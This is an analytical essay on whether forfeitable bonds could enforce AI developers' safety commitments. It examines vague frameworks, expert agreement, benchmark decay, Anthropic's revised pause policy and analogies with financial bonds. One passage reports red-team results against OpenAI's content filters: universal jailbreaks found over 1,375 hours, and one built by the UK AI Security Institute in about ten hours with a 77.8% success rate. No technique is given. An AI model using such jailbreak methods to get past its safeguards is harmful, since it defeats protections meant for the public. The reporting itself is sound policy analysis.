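Violations are hard to define because each developer writes the text that the state would enforce. When a clause has two plausible readings, it's unclear whether a judge should go by what the company meant or what an outsider would have understood. Judges interpreting contracts sometimes read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but they may be less willing to do so when the result is a penalty. It's also unclear whether a note in a safety report published on the day of a model's release can clarify the developer's framework or amounts to changing the rules after breaking them. Calvin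 complained that if the framework needed updating, OpenAI should have done it before the release.

OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for compliance, so the parties in a later case might first have to argue about which framework binds the company.

There is little enforcement to learn from. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Her July article on the same dispute mentions no ruling or fine, though an investigation could be under way without the public knowing.

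The fines are small, although Nolan reports that the total could reach millions depending on how serious the breach is and how long it lasts. In the spending example, even a developer certain of being caught would rather pay the maximum of $1 million for a violation than spend $50 million on safeguards. A developer might still comply to protect its reputation, but then the fine adds little deterrence. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of a company, which may choose its own plan and change it as needed, provided that it follows the plan and is honest about it.

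### Frameworks with no stated limit on risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem is much wider than OpenAI's clause. Its researchers, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a supporting quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

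The most important result for an adjudicator is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is prepared to accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, and to pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. Two adjudicators given such a pair could work out roughly what "adequate" meant for that company. But many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any test for them.

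Companies also left themselves discretion over the most important decisions. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" applied even to pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Several companies measured their risks against those of competitors, so the standard would fall if everyone became less careful. For example, OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, though OpenAI promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

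Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involved subjective judgment, that it recorded whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also acknowledge that a company's documents may not reflect what it does. A developer with a score of 20% could therefore have excellent safeguards and a vague policy. Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, also led the work from which they took their ideal framework, so the percentages partly measure how far companies agree with SaferAI.

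A vague policy makes judgments less predictable because it gives an adjudicator no company figure to start from. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague commitments make it hard to predict decisions or to tell whether companies have kept their word. The parties to a bond could agree on a risk tolerance in their contract, but none of the twelve companies had done this well in public.

### How far expert judges agree

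A developer can more easily predict an adjudicator's verdict if different experts would reach the same one. The best evidence would be a study in which several qualified people independently judged the same safeguards, but none seems to have been published. Outside groups have rated developers' policies, but they used different criteria, so a company's ranks in two indexes are weak evidence of whether the raters disagree.

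The 75.6% agreement that Wang and colleagues found between two scorers of the White House commitments is one of the few usable figures. Suppose each scorer independently reaches the right answer with probability *p*. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*agreement = p² + (1 − p)²*

An agreement rate of 75.6% implies that *p* is about 0.86. If adjudicators of a safeguards clause were equally accurate, a developer with poor safeguards would lose its bond 86% of the time and one with good safeguards 14% of the time. The deterrent from a $100 million bond would be about $72 million. At 60% agreement it would be $45 million, and at 50% it would be zero. The $30 million figure in the original safeguards example is pessimistic, since adjudicators with the odds it assumes would agree with each other only 52% to 58% of the time.

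Experts may not need to agree very closely for a standard to deter, because they may still agree about terrible safeguards when they can't agree about average ones. In the spending example with a standard deviation of $20 million, a developer that spends $10 million on safeguards loses its bond 98% of the time, and one that spends $90 million keeps it 98% of the time. An adjudicator would also have more time than the two scorers, would hear both sides and could ask for evidence that the company hadn't published.

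Sceptics can reply that the scorers had an easier job, because they looked for statements in public documents, whereas an adjudicator must decide how much protection is enough. The formula also assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. Experts who share a bias can agree and still be wrong. For example, experts who always found for the developer would agree 100% of the time, but their decisions would not deter developers from breaking their commitments.

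The GPT-5.3-Codex safety report gives the sceptics some evidence. Testers submitted 279 examples of content that they thought one of OpenAI's filters should have blocked. OpenAI counted an example only if two expert reviewers agreed that it broke the rules, and 132 (47%) met that standard. Some of the others may have failed for reasons other than disagreement between the reviewers. But OpenAI acknowledges that experts may disagree about borderline cases even when they share detailed definitions, and those definitions were far more specific than "adequate".

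The same report shows how differently people could judge one set of safeguards. Testers who attacked the filter on earlier models spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get forbidden answers to many requests, and found six that worked on every test request and fourteen that worked on most. The UK AI Security Institute then developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of requests supplied by OpenAI, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's internal safety group still concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, partly because the company could detect and ban users who broke through.

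An adjudicator could defensibly accept that conclusion or decide that a barrier that can be broken in ten hours is inadequate. The sceptics' case seems strongest here, because the disagreement is about how much protection a society should expect, and more test results wouldn't resolve it. On the evidence so far, a bare promise of "adequate safeguards" would probably deter a developer from having almost none. It would give much less guidance to a developer that has several layers of protection and a known way to get past them, as frontier developers in 2026 typically do.

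A researcher could test quite cheaply how predictable these judgments are, before anyone has to stake $100 million on them. The researcher could give ten qualified reviewers the same twenty files on safeguards, ranging from poor to excellent, and ask each reviewer which developers should lose their money. At a day per file, the test would take 200 days of expert time and cost perhaps half a million dollars.

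## How long a trigger written in advance stays right

A drafter who doubts that adjudicators would agree on what counts as "adequate safeguards" can list the required safeguards in the contract instead. The list takes more work to write than the phrase, and AI changes so quickly that the list may be out of date before the bank returns the deposit.

### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares these costs for laws. A rule usually costs more to create, and a standard costs more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. A legislature writes a rule once, however often people use it, so rules make most sense for situations that come up often.

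A safeguards clause applies each time the developer releases a new model. Suppose the parties pay $2 million to draft a full list of safeguards, and the developer then pays $50,000 per release for advice on whether it complies. Negotiating the phrase "adequate safeguards" instead costs only $200,000, but advice on what it requires costs $300,000 per release. There is also a 10% chance of a $1 million dispute over the phrase during the contract, which adds an expected $100,000.

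| Releases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.05 million | $0.6 million |
| 6 | $2.3 million | $2.1 million |
| 7 | $2.35 million | $2.4 million |
| 10 | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard at the seventh release. If each release had its own 10% chance of a dispute, the standard would cost $4.2 million after ten releases, and the rule would be cheaper from the sixth.

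These figures assume that the list stays right. If it is instead obsolete after five releases, and the parties pay another $2 million to rewrite it, ten releases cost $4.5 million under the rule, and the standard is once again cheaper. The rule saves $250,000 in advice per release, so a rewrite has to last eight releases to earn back its cost. For a developer that releases a major model every quarter, eight releases take two years, which is the whole term of the deposit.

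The parties may also fail to agree on a rewrite. The developer has no reason to reopen a list that has become too easy to satisfy, and the recipient stands to gain $100 million by leaving an impossible one alone. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when it is cheaper to find out what the rule requires. This becomes a drawback once the rule is out of date, because the developer may keep paying for a filter that attackers learned to evade a year ago.

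Some rules, such as "Publish a risk report by 30 June 2027", will mean the same thing on the deadline as when the parties signed. But a rule that depends on a measurement of what AI models can do is useful only as long as the measurement is.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

A drafter looking for a hard measure of AI capability in July 2025 might have chosen FrontierMath Tier 4, the research organisation Epoch AI's most difficult set of mathematics problems. The best score at its launch that month was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

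A contract that required an outside evaluation of any model scoring above 50% would now cover Astra and, before long, presumably every leading model. That might be a good policy, but the benchmark would no longer identify the models that need special attention. A clause that instead required a new assessment after a ten-point gain, like the one suggested earlier for Google's Deep Think, could never apply to Astra's successors, because Astra is only 2.4 points below the maximum score.

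The test itself also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI (2026) published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The new version has 43 problems, down from 50, and was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A contract that named the original set would tie the deposit to questions that Epoch AI has since corrected.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached "at least 16 hours".

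If a contract required stronger security once a model's horizon passed 12 hours, Mythos would clearly qualify. If the threshold were 40 hours, Mythos might have passed it, but the claimant would have no reliable number to show an adjudicator, and a more capable model would be no easier to measure. Even within the measurable range, estimates can change. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would take a model from 14 hours to 11.2, back under the 12-hour threshold.

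A threshold set far above what current models can do would not stay out of reach for long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year deposit, and within a year models would reach a threshold set at eight times the current record.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since 3 September.

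Anyone can still run the benchmark, so a trigger tied to it would keep producing verdicts. But faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them. The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, and a 90% threshold would then mainly catch models that had memorized some of the answers.

None of these would have been a careless choice in July 2025, but the last of the three failed with about ten months left on a two-year deposit signed that month. Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about its own thresholds, and now says in its safety framework that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

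### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had previously tried to say more in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If a model crossed a capability threshold before those measures were ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

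On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with version 3.0. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contains a promise to delay development and deployment. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It lapses when the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which is too vague to determine whether a deposit should be forfeited.

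The new policy offers a drafter some better dates. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, and each must describe its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Outsiders can check the interval by comparing the dates of consecutive reports. A contract should use only the six-month limit, because enforcing the three-month minimum would make it a breach to publish a report early. The company also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, but outsiders can't see when it makes that determination.

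Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. His account of why the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's judgment applies to any trigger that depends on a dangerous capability. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once that happened. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic could achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

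Declaring that a model had crossed the line would therefore have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, but nobody can make a compelling case that it is high. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer show convincingly enough that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing alone in that zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

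This created the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this pressure could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk. Karnofsky expects the new risk reports to be more honest because a frank conclusion brings no drastic penalty.

Karnofsky thinks some hard targets can work. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much more resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. But in 2023, when Anthropic wrote the first version, it would have been difficult to tell which targets were achievable. Karnofsky himself had assumed that companies would object to whatever they couldn't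 achieve.

Critics have a simpler explanation. Gallagher argues that companies seem to drop any safety commitment that conflicts with releasing a model. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", since investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate promises that cut into their returns. She also quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments he now calls a mistake.

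Karnofsky replies that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that Anthropic had always warned in the old policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Still, a promise to pause requires nothing of a developer until a model becomes dangerous, so it was always going to become hard to keep at the moment when it mattered. The critics think the promise was meant to work this way, which Karnofsky considers a design flaw.

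On 10 February, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the model's risks, not a pause. The report gives some support both to Karnofsky's view that the thresholds were less clear than they had looked on paper and to the critics' view that Anthropic abandoned them as its models approached them.

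A $100 million deposit would probably not have changed the outcome. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue then at nearly $20 billion, so the deposit would have equalled about two days' revenue. A company facing a pause of months or years would rather lose that much than pause. A large enough deposit would have held Anthropic to its promise, but only if someone other than Anthropic decided when a model had crossed the threshold.

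### What revisions do to promises

Anthropic's rewrite was unusually large, but other companies' frameworks have also tended to loosen. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked 710 commitment instances across twelve revisions by seven developers and recorded whether each new version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it affected a feature such as the commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company.

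Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. The study counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings; without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. The revisions also added 173 commitments. The figures below come from five of the twelve revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
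|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

A count like this gives a trivial commitment the same weight as a vital one. A developer might also have good reasons for dropping twenty old promises and adding ten better ones. But the additions may not help the recipient of a deposit that depends on one particular promise.

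Zhu also checked whether a reader could tell what had changed from each company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Eight of the twelve revisions had such an account (xAI's four had none). The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions. This includes the 30% of changes that the accounts gave no indication of, as well as changes where the account named the type of commitment but not what happened to it. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. A later version removed both the doubling and the dates, while Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

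The 75% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the repeat coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who had designed the categories. Anthropic makes Claude, and its own framework was in the sample. On a sample of fifty cases, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully, partly or not at all. Raw agreement there was 76%, nearly the same as the rate between the two people who scored the White House commitments. After correction for chance, it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

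This disagreement affects one of the five triggers tested earlier on the incidents of 2026, the one that fires when a developer changes its framework without announcing it. Zhu's coders disagreed about what counts as announcing, so the trigger is harder to check than it looked. A drafter can avoid the problem by requiring a redline, a copy of the document that marks every change. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions but did not publish one for version 3.0.

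### The framework as signed or as amended

Instead of listing safeguards, a contract can require the developer to follow its own safety framework. It must then say whether that means the framework as it stood at signing or "as amended" since. The choice matters a great deal, as some of Anthropic's revisions to its framework show.

| Anthropic's change | Deposit tied to the old text | Deposit tied to the text as amended |
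|---|---|---|
| October 2024: longer interval between evaluations | Evaluate every three months | Evaluate every six months |
| May 2025: narrower security standard | Guard against some sophisticated insiders | No duty to guard against them |
| February 2026: narrower promise to pause | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay only with a significant lead |
| April 2026: clearer threshold for AI research | Argue over an ambiguous threshold | Apply the clearer one |

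Anthropic made the October 2024 change after the late evaluations described earlier, so that its staff would not have to rush. The company called the May 2025 change minor, but made it in the same month that it activated the protections that included the standard. Karnofsky thinks stopping sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available. Both changes would have applied to a deposit tied to the amended text, whether or not they were wise.

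The April 2026 change shows the advantage of a contract that follows amendments. Version 3.0 had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and within six weeks Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. A contract fixed to version 3.0 would have kept the ambiguity until the deposit expired.

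But a developer that controls the amendments also controls the trigger. If breaking a promise would save the developer $50 million, and removing the promise from its framework would cost $5 million in legal work and bad publicity, it will remove the promise first and keep its deposit. The deterrent can't exceed the cost of an amendment, so raising the deposit from $100 million to $1 billion would make no difference. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

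California's SB 53 similarly lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no sign that companies described their revisions more clearly after the law took effect, but eight revisions are too few to show much.

A contract fixed to the old text stops the developer from changing its promise unilaterally, but the contract has to identify that text reliably. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file at the same address or under the same version label, and two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate framework it wrote for California's law. A contract that cites "version 2" may therefore refer to two different documents, or to one the public can no longer read, so the parties should attach the full text.

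A fixed text also holds the developer to any mistakes it contains, unless the recipient agrees to correct them. A shorter term would limit the damage, because a six-month deposit leaves less time for a benchmark to saturate or a threshold to stop making sense. But a developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold in the spring could let the deposit expire in the winter and not sign another.

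## What three kinds of financial bond show about triggers

Catastrophe bonds, a market worth about $47 billion in 2024, sometimes have triggers based on barometer readings. A barometer reading will mean the same thing in four years, which makes it a safer basis for a long contract than a score on an AI benchmark. Two other kinds of bond have triggers closer to those an AI developer might agree to. Some bank bonds lose their value when a regulator decides that the bank is no longer viable, and some corporate bonds pay more interest when the borrower misses a target it chose for itself.

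### Catastrophe bonds and basis risk

The AI risk bonds proposal uses the structure of catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond lose some or all of their money to an insurer or government if a disaster meets the bond's written conditions, and otherwise get it back with interest.

A catastrophe bond's trigger can be the actual loss or a physical reading such as wind speed or air pressure, which is called a parametric trigger. A loss trigger ties the payout to the damage that occurred, but adding up the damage takes time and the two sides can disagree about what counts. A physical reading is available quickly and leaves little to argue about, but it is only a proxy for the damage. The risk that the payout won't match the loss is called basis risk. The bond may pay nothing after a ruinous storm, or pay in full after a fierce storm that does little damage. The corresponding errors in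 a safety commitment are missing a real breach and forfeiting the money when no breach occurred.

Jamaica's bonds show how a parametric trigger works. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding sea. Each box has a threshold for a storm's central pressure, which is lower in stronger hurricanes. If a storm crosses a box while its pressure is below the threshold, Jamaica receives 30% to 100% of the money, with larger payouts for lower pressures. The US National Hurricane Center, rather than Jamaica or the investors, publishes the pressure reading, and an outside firm calculates the payout.

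In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica. It crossed six of the 19 areas in the country's $150 million bond, but its pressure was too high in all of them to trigger a payment (Insurance Journal, 2024). Officials had declared the whole country a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024), Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's risk-modelling business says that the pressure was "one or two millibars too high in one or two zones". The trade publication Artemis reports a pressure of 959 millibars when the storm was closest to Jamaica, so the storm missed the threshold by about 0.2%.

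Hurricane Melissa triggered the same bond in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) announced that the storm's pressure and path qualified Jamaica for the full $150 million. The outside firm had confirmed this nine days after Melissa reached land, sooner than most disputes over "adequate safeguards" would be settled. Xuan You writes in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* that Jamaica had the money by December.

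The sliding scale didn't soften the result after Beryl because its lowest payout is 30%. A difference of one or two millibars separated no payout from at least $45 million. A scale that started near zero would hardly have helped Jamaica that summer, but it matters more when the outcome depends on a promisor, not a storm, because a promisor can deliberately stay on the side of a threshold that favors it.

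After Hurricane Beryl, the V20 group of countries highly exposed to climate change complained that such triggers were too rigid. World Bank officials replied that the bonds are for rare disasters and that easier triggers would cost more. Jamaica's next bond, issued in May 2026, provides $200 million of cover for four years. The modellers put the chance of any payout at 3.86% a year, or about one in seven over the four years. Each year, the expected payout is 2.48% of the cover, about $5 million, and investors receive a risk margin of 6.75%, or $13.5 million. A looser trigger would raise both the expected payout and the margin.

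Jamaica bought that larger bond with the same type of trigger, which suggests that its government can tolerate basis risk. This is weak evidence, since the earlier bond had just paid out in full after Hurricane Melissa. The Philippines let its own catastrophe bond lapse in 2022 and chose insurance based on actual losses instead. Jamaica could also cope more easily when its bond did not pay after Beryl, because the bond was only the top layer of its protection. The lower layers were budget reserves, standby credit and a regional insurance pool, which did pay Jamaica a smaller sum after Beryl.

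You, an actuary at Munich Re, advises showing buyers how a trigger would behave across a range of plausible disasters, and where the payout would differ from the loss. The test of five checkable triggers on the AI incidents of summer 2026 was a crude version of that exercise. Four of the five would have paid nothing in any of the three cases, which is a lot of basis risk. A developer and the recipient of its deposit could run a better version before signing by inventing a few dozen incidents and agreeing which ones should cost the developer money.

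### Bank bonds that a regulator can wipe out

Banks sell a type of bond called Additional Tier 1, or AT1, which counts toward the capital that protects depositors against losses. If a bank gets into serious trouble, it writes the bonds off or converts them into shares. Regulators introduced these bonds after the 2008 crisis so that investors, who earn extra interest for the risk, would bear losses before taxpayers did.

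One common trigger is a numerical threshold. AWP's *Julius Bär platziert unbefristete nachrangige Anleihen über 400 Mio Dollar* describes a Swiss bank's $400 million issue of bonds paying 8% interest. The bonds convert into shares if the bank's core capital falls below 5.125% of its risk-weighted assets. The other trigger is a judgment, usually made by the bank's regulator, that the bank is no longer viable. Regulators want both because a bank can fail while its capital ratio still looks healthy. If depositors all withdraw their money at once, the bank may run out of cash long before its accounts show a loss.

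Credit Suisse failed in roughly this way in March 2023. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take it over. The same day, the government amended an emergency ordinance to let FINMA, the financial regulator, order write-offs, and FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds. Their face value was about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received some compensation in the takeover.

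About 3,000 bondholders went to court, and in October 2025 they won an initial ruling. According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the "viability event" defined in the contract had not happened. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the court read the prospectus to mean that state liquidity support did not count as strengthening the bank's capital. The court also found that the order lacked an adequate basis in legislation and that the emergency provision violated the constitution. It revoked the order but hasn't yet decided whether the bondholders get their bonds back.

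FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS also appealed. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the Supreme Court suspended the ruling in the meantime, so the bonds remain worthless. In October 2026 Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* described UBS's appeal as still pending. The judgment took one day to apply, but it is still uncertain more than three and a half years later whether it was lawful.

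Arbitrators in a US case considered much the same question as the Swiss court and disagreed with it. Two former Credit Suisse managers had lost bonuses linked to the AT1 bonds when FINMA gave its order. They argued that FINMA had no legal basis for the order because the bank met its minimum capital requirements, according to AWP's *UBS gewinnt laut Bloomberg US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager*. The arbitrators rejected this argument, which had persuaded the Swiss judges. The case concerned bonuses, so it doesn't decide what the bondholders are owed, but it suggests that experienced adjudicators can reach opposite views of a viability judgment even when the capital figures aren't in dispute.

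India's Yes Bank was much more clearly unsound when it failed. Financial Express' *The rationale behind AT1 bonds* puts the bank's core capital ratio at 0.6% in December 2019, against a required 7.375%. In March 2020 the authorities suspended the bank's normal business and put an administrator in charge. A draft rescue plan would have written off the AT1 bonds, worth 84.15 billion rupees. The final plan of 13 March left out the write-off, but the administrator ordered it the next day.

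India's Supreme Court ruled against the write-off on 15 October 2026. Mansukhlal Hiralal & Company's *Supreme Court Holds Yes Bank Administrator Lacked Authority To Write Off* (2026) gives two main reasons: the decision belonged to the central bank, not the administrator, and it had to come before the rescue plan took effect. Financial Express objects that the bonds existed to absorb losses in exactly this situation. That seems right as economics, but the contract and the regulations had assigned the decision to someone other than the administrator.

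The two failures show what each kind of trigger would have caught. The middle column applies Julius Bär's threshold to both banks.

| | Core capital below 5.125% | Judgment that the bank isn't viable |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Probably not met, since the bank satisfied its capital requirements | Applied in a day, revoked by a court after two and a half years, appeal pending |
| Yes Bank, 2020 | Clearly met, on the December figures | Applied by the wrong official, set aside for good after six and a half years |

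A trigger based on a capital ratio would have settled the Yes Bank case with one line from the bank's accounts, but it would not have written down Credit Suisse's bonds while the state arranged a rescue.

The Yes Bank ruling also shows why a safeguards clause should name the person who decides and set a deadline for the decision. A court can overturn even a correct verdict if the wrong person made it. The Swiss appeal raises the question of who holds the money while the case is in court. If the bank pays a research fund as soon as the adjudicator rules, the fund may have spent the $100 million by the time a court reverses the ruling. If the bank holds the money until the last appeal, a developer can delay its loss for years.

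### Enel's missed emissions target

A sustainability-linked bond is closer to a forfeitable commitment, because the borrower itself pays for missing a target. The borrower can spend the money on anything, but it promises to reach a company-wide goal, such as lower emissions, by a certain date. If it misses, the interest rate rises. Enel, an Italian electricity company, issued the first such bond in 2019 and became the largest corporate issuer.

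Enel promised to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases) per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. It emitted 229 grams in 2022, and TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* gives the 2023 result as 160. That was an impressive 30% fall in one year, but it missed the target by 12 grams, so the interest rate on ten bonds rose by a quarter of a percentage point.

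Enel's target worked very well as a trigger, and nobody needed a hearing when the final number came out. Outsiders had also expected the miss. Enel's published figure for the first half of 2023 was 173 grams, and when Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* appeared that October, the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank, had just called success "highly unlikely".

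Enel also had a decent excuse, since the Italian and Spanish governments had made power companies burn more coal after Russia invaded Ukraine. If the bonds had required only "reasonable efforts", or had made an exception for government orders, Enel could have argued for months that it owed nothing. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* notes that the company did not try to avoid paying. The excuse did let Enel keep its reputation, which, according to the article, would have been more painful to lose than the money.

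The penalty's small size may explain why Enel paid so readily. The missed target affected about €10 billion of bonds, so an increase of a quarter of a percentage point came to roughly €25 million a year. Leung (2024), in *Takeaways from Enel’s sustainability-linked bonds performance targets*, calculated that this was 1% of Enel's interest costs and 0.1% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* gives an estimated total of €83 million over the bonds' remaining lives. Enel had also linked a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the penalty there was only a twentieth of a percentage point, or €6.75 million a year if Enel borrowed the full amount.

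In the deterrence formula, the difference between the two probabilities was close to its maximum of 1, but the sum it multiplied was tiny. A company that needed to run its coal plants would hardly have closed them to save €25 million. An AI developer with $100 million at stake would have more reason than Enel to demand exceptions before signing and to use them afterwards.

Critics of these bonds say that companies choose targets they are sure to reach. When Enel set its target in 2020, it meant a 64% cut from the 2017 level, and Leung thought it was probably ambitious enough. That is better evidence of ambition than Enel's failure to meet the target. Analysts at the rating firm Sustainable Fitch, quoted by IPE, a magazine for pension investors, answered the critics that the miss proved the target had been ambitious, but I don't think it does, because a war can make an easy target hard.

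Enel's next targets were less demanding. Leung found that its goal for 2026, 125 grams, was only 3.8% below its existing goal for 2025. It would then have to cut emissions by an average of 13% a year to reach its 2030 goal of 72 grams. The company also lowered its targets for the share of renewable power in its capacity, from 76% to 73% for 2025 and from 85% to 80% for 2030. It announced the new targets in January 2024, when it could already suspect that it had missed the 2023 target. The expected penalty may not have been the reason, since Enel had also scaled back its plans to build wind and solar plants. But an AI developer that had just lost a deposit would be similarly tempted to set easier targets in its next commitment.

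The choice of measure also gave Enel some leeway in meeting its target. In 2022 it sold its Russian power plants, which mostly burned fossil fuels, and its emissions per kilowatt-hour fell, although the new owner could keep running the plants. Enel restated the 2017 baseline from 416 grams to 365 but left the target at 148, which reduced the required cut from 64% to 59%. The effect was modest, and nothing suggests that Enel sold the plants to save interest on its bonds. A developer could do something similar by moving its riskiest model to a subsidiary or a partner, so a safety contract should specify what happens to the promise when the developer transfers a model.

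A late test date can make a small penalty even smaller. Enel's January 2024 release, carried by FinancialReports, describes a €750 million bond that runs until July 2028. Its interest rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point unless Enel meets two targets on 31 December 2026, one of which is the 125 grams. Even if the increase began on the day of the test, it would last less than nineteen months and cost Enel about €3 million, or 0.4% of the amount borrowed. If the test had come after one year, the same increase could have cost up to €6.6 million. Some borrowers can also avoid the test by repaying the bond early, if its terms allow that.

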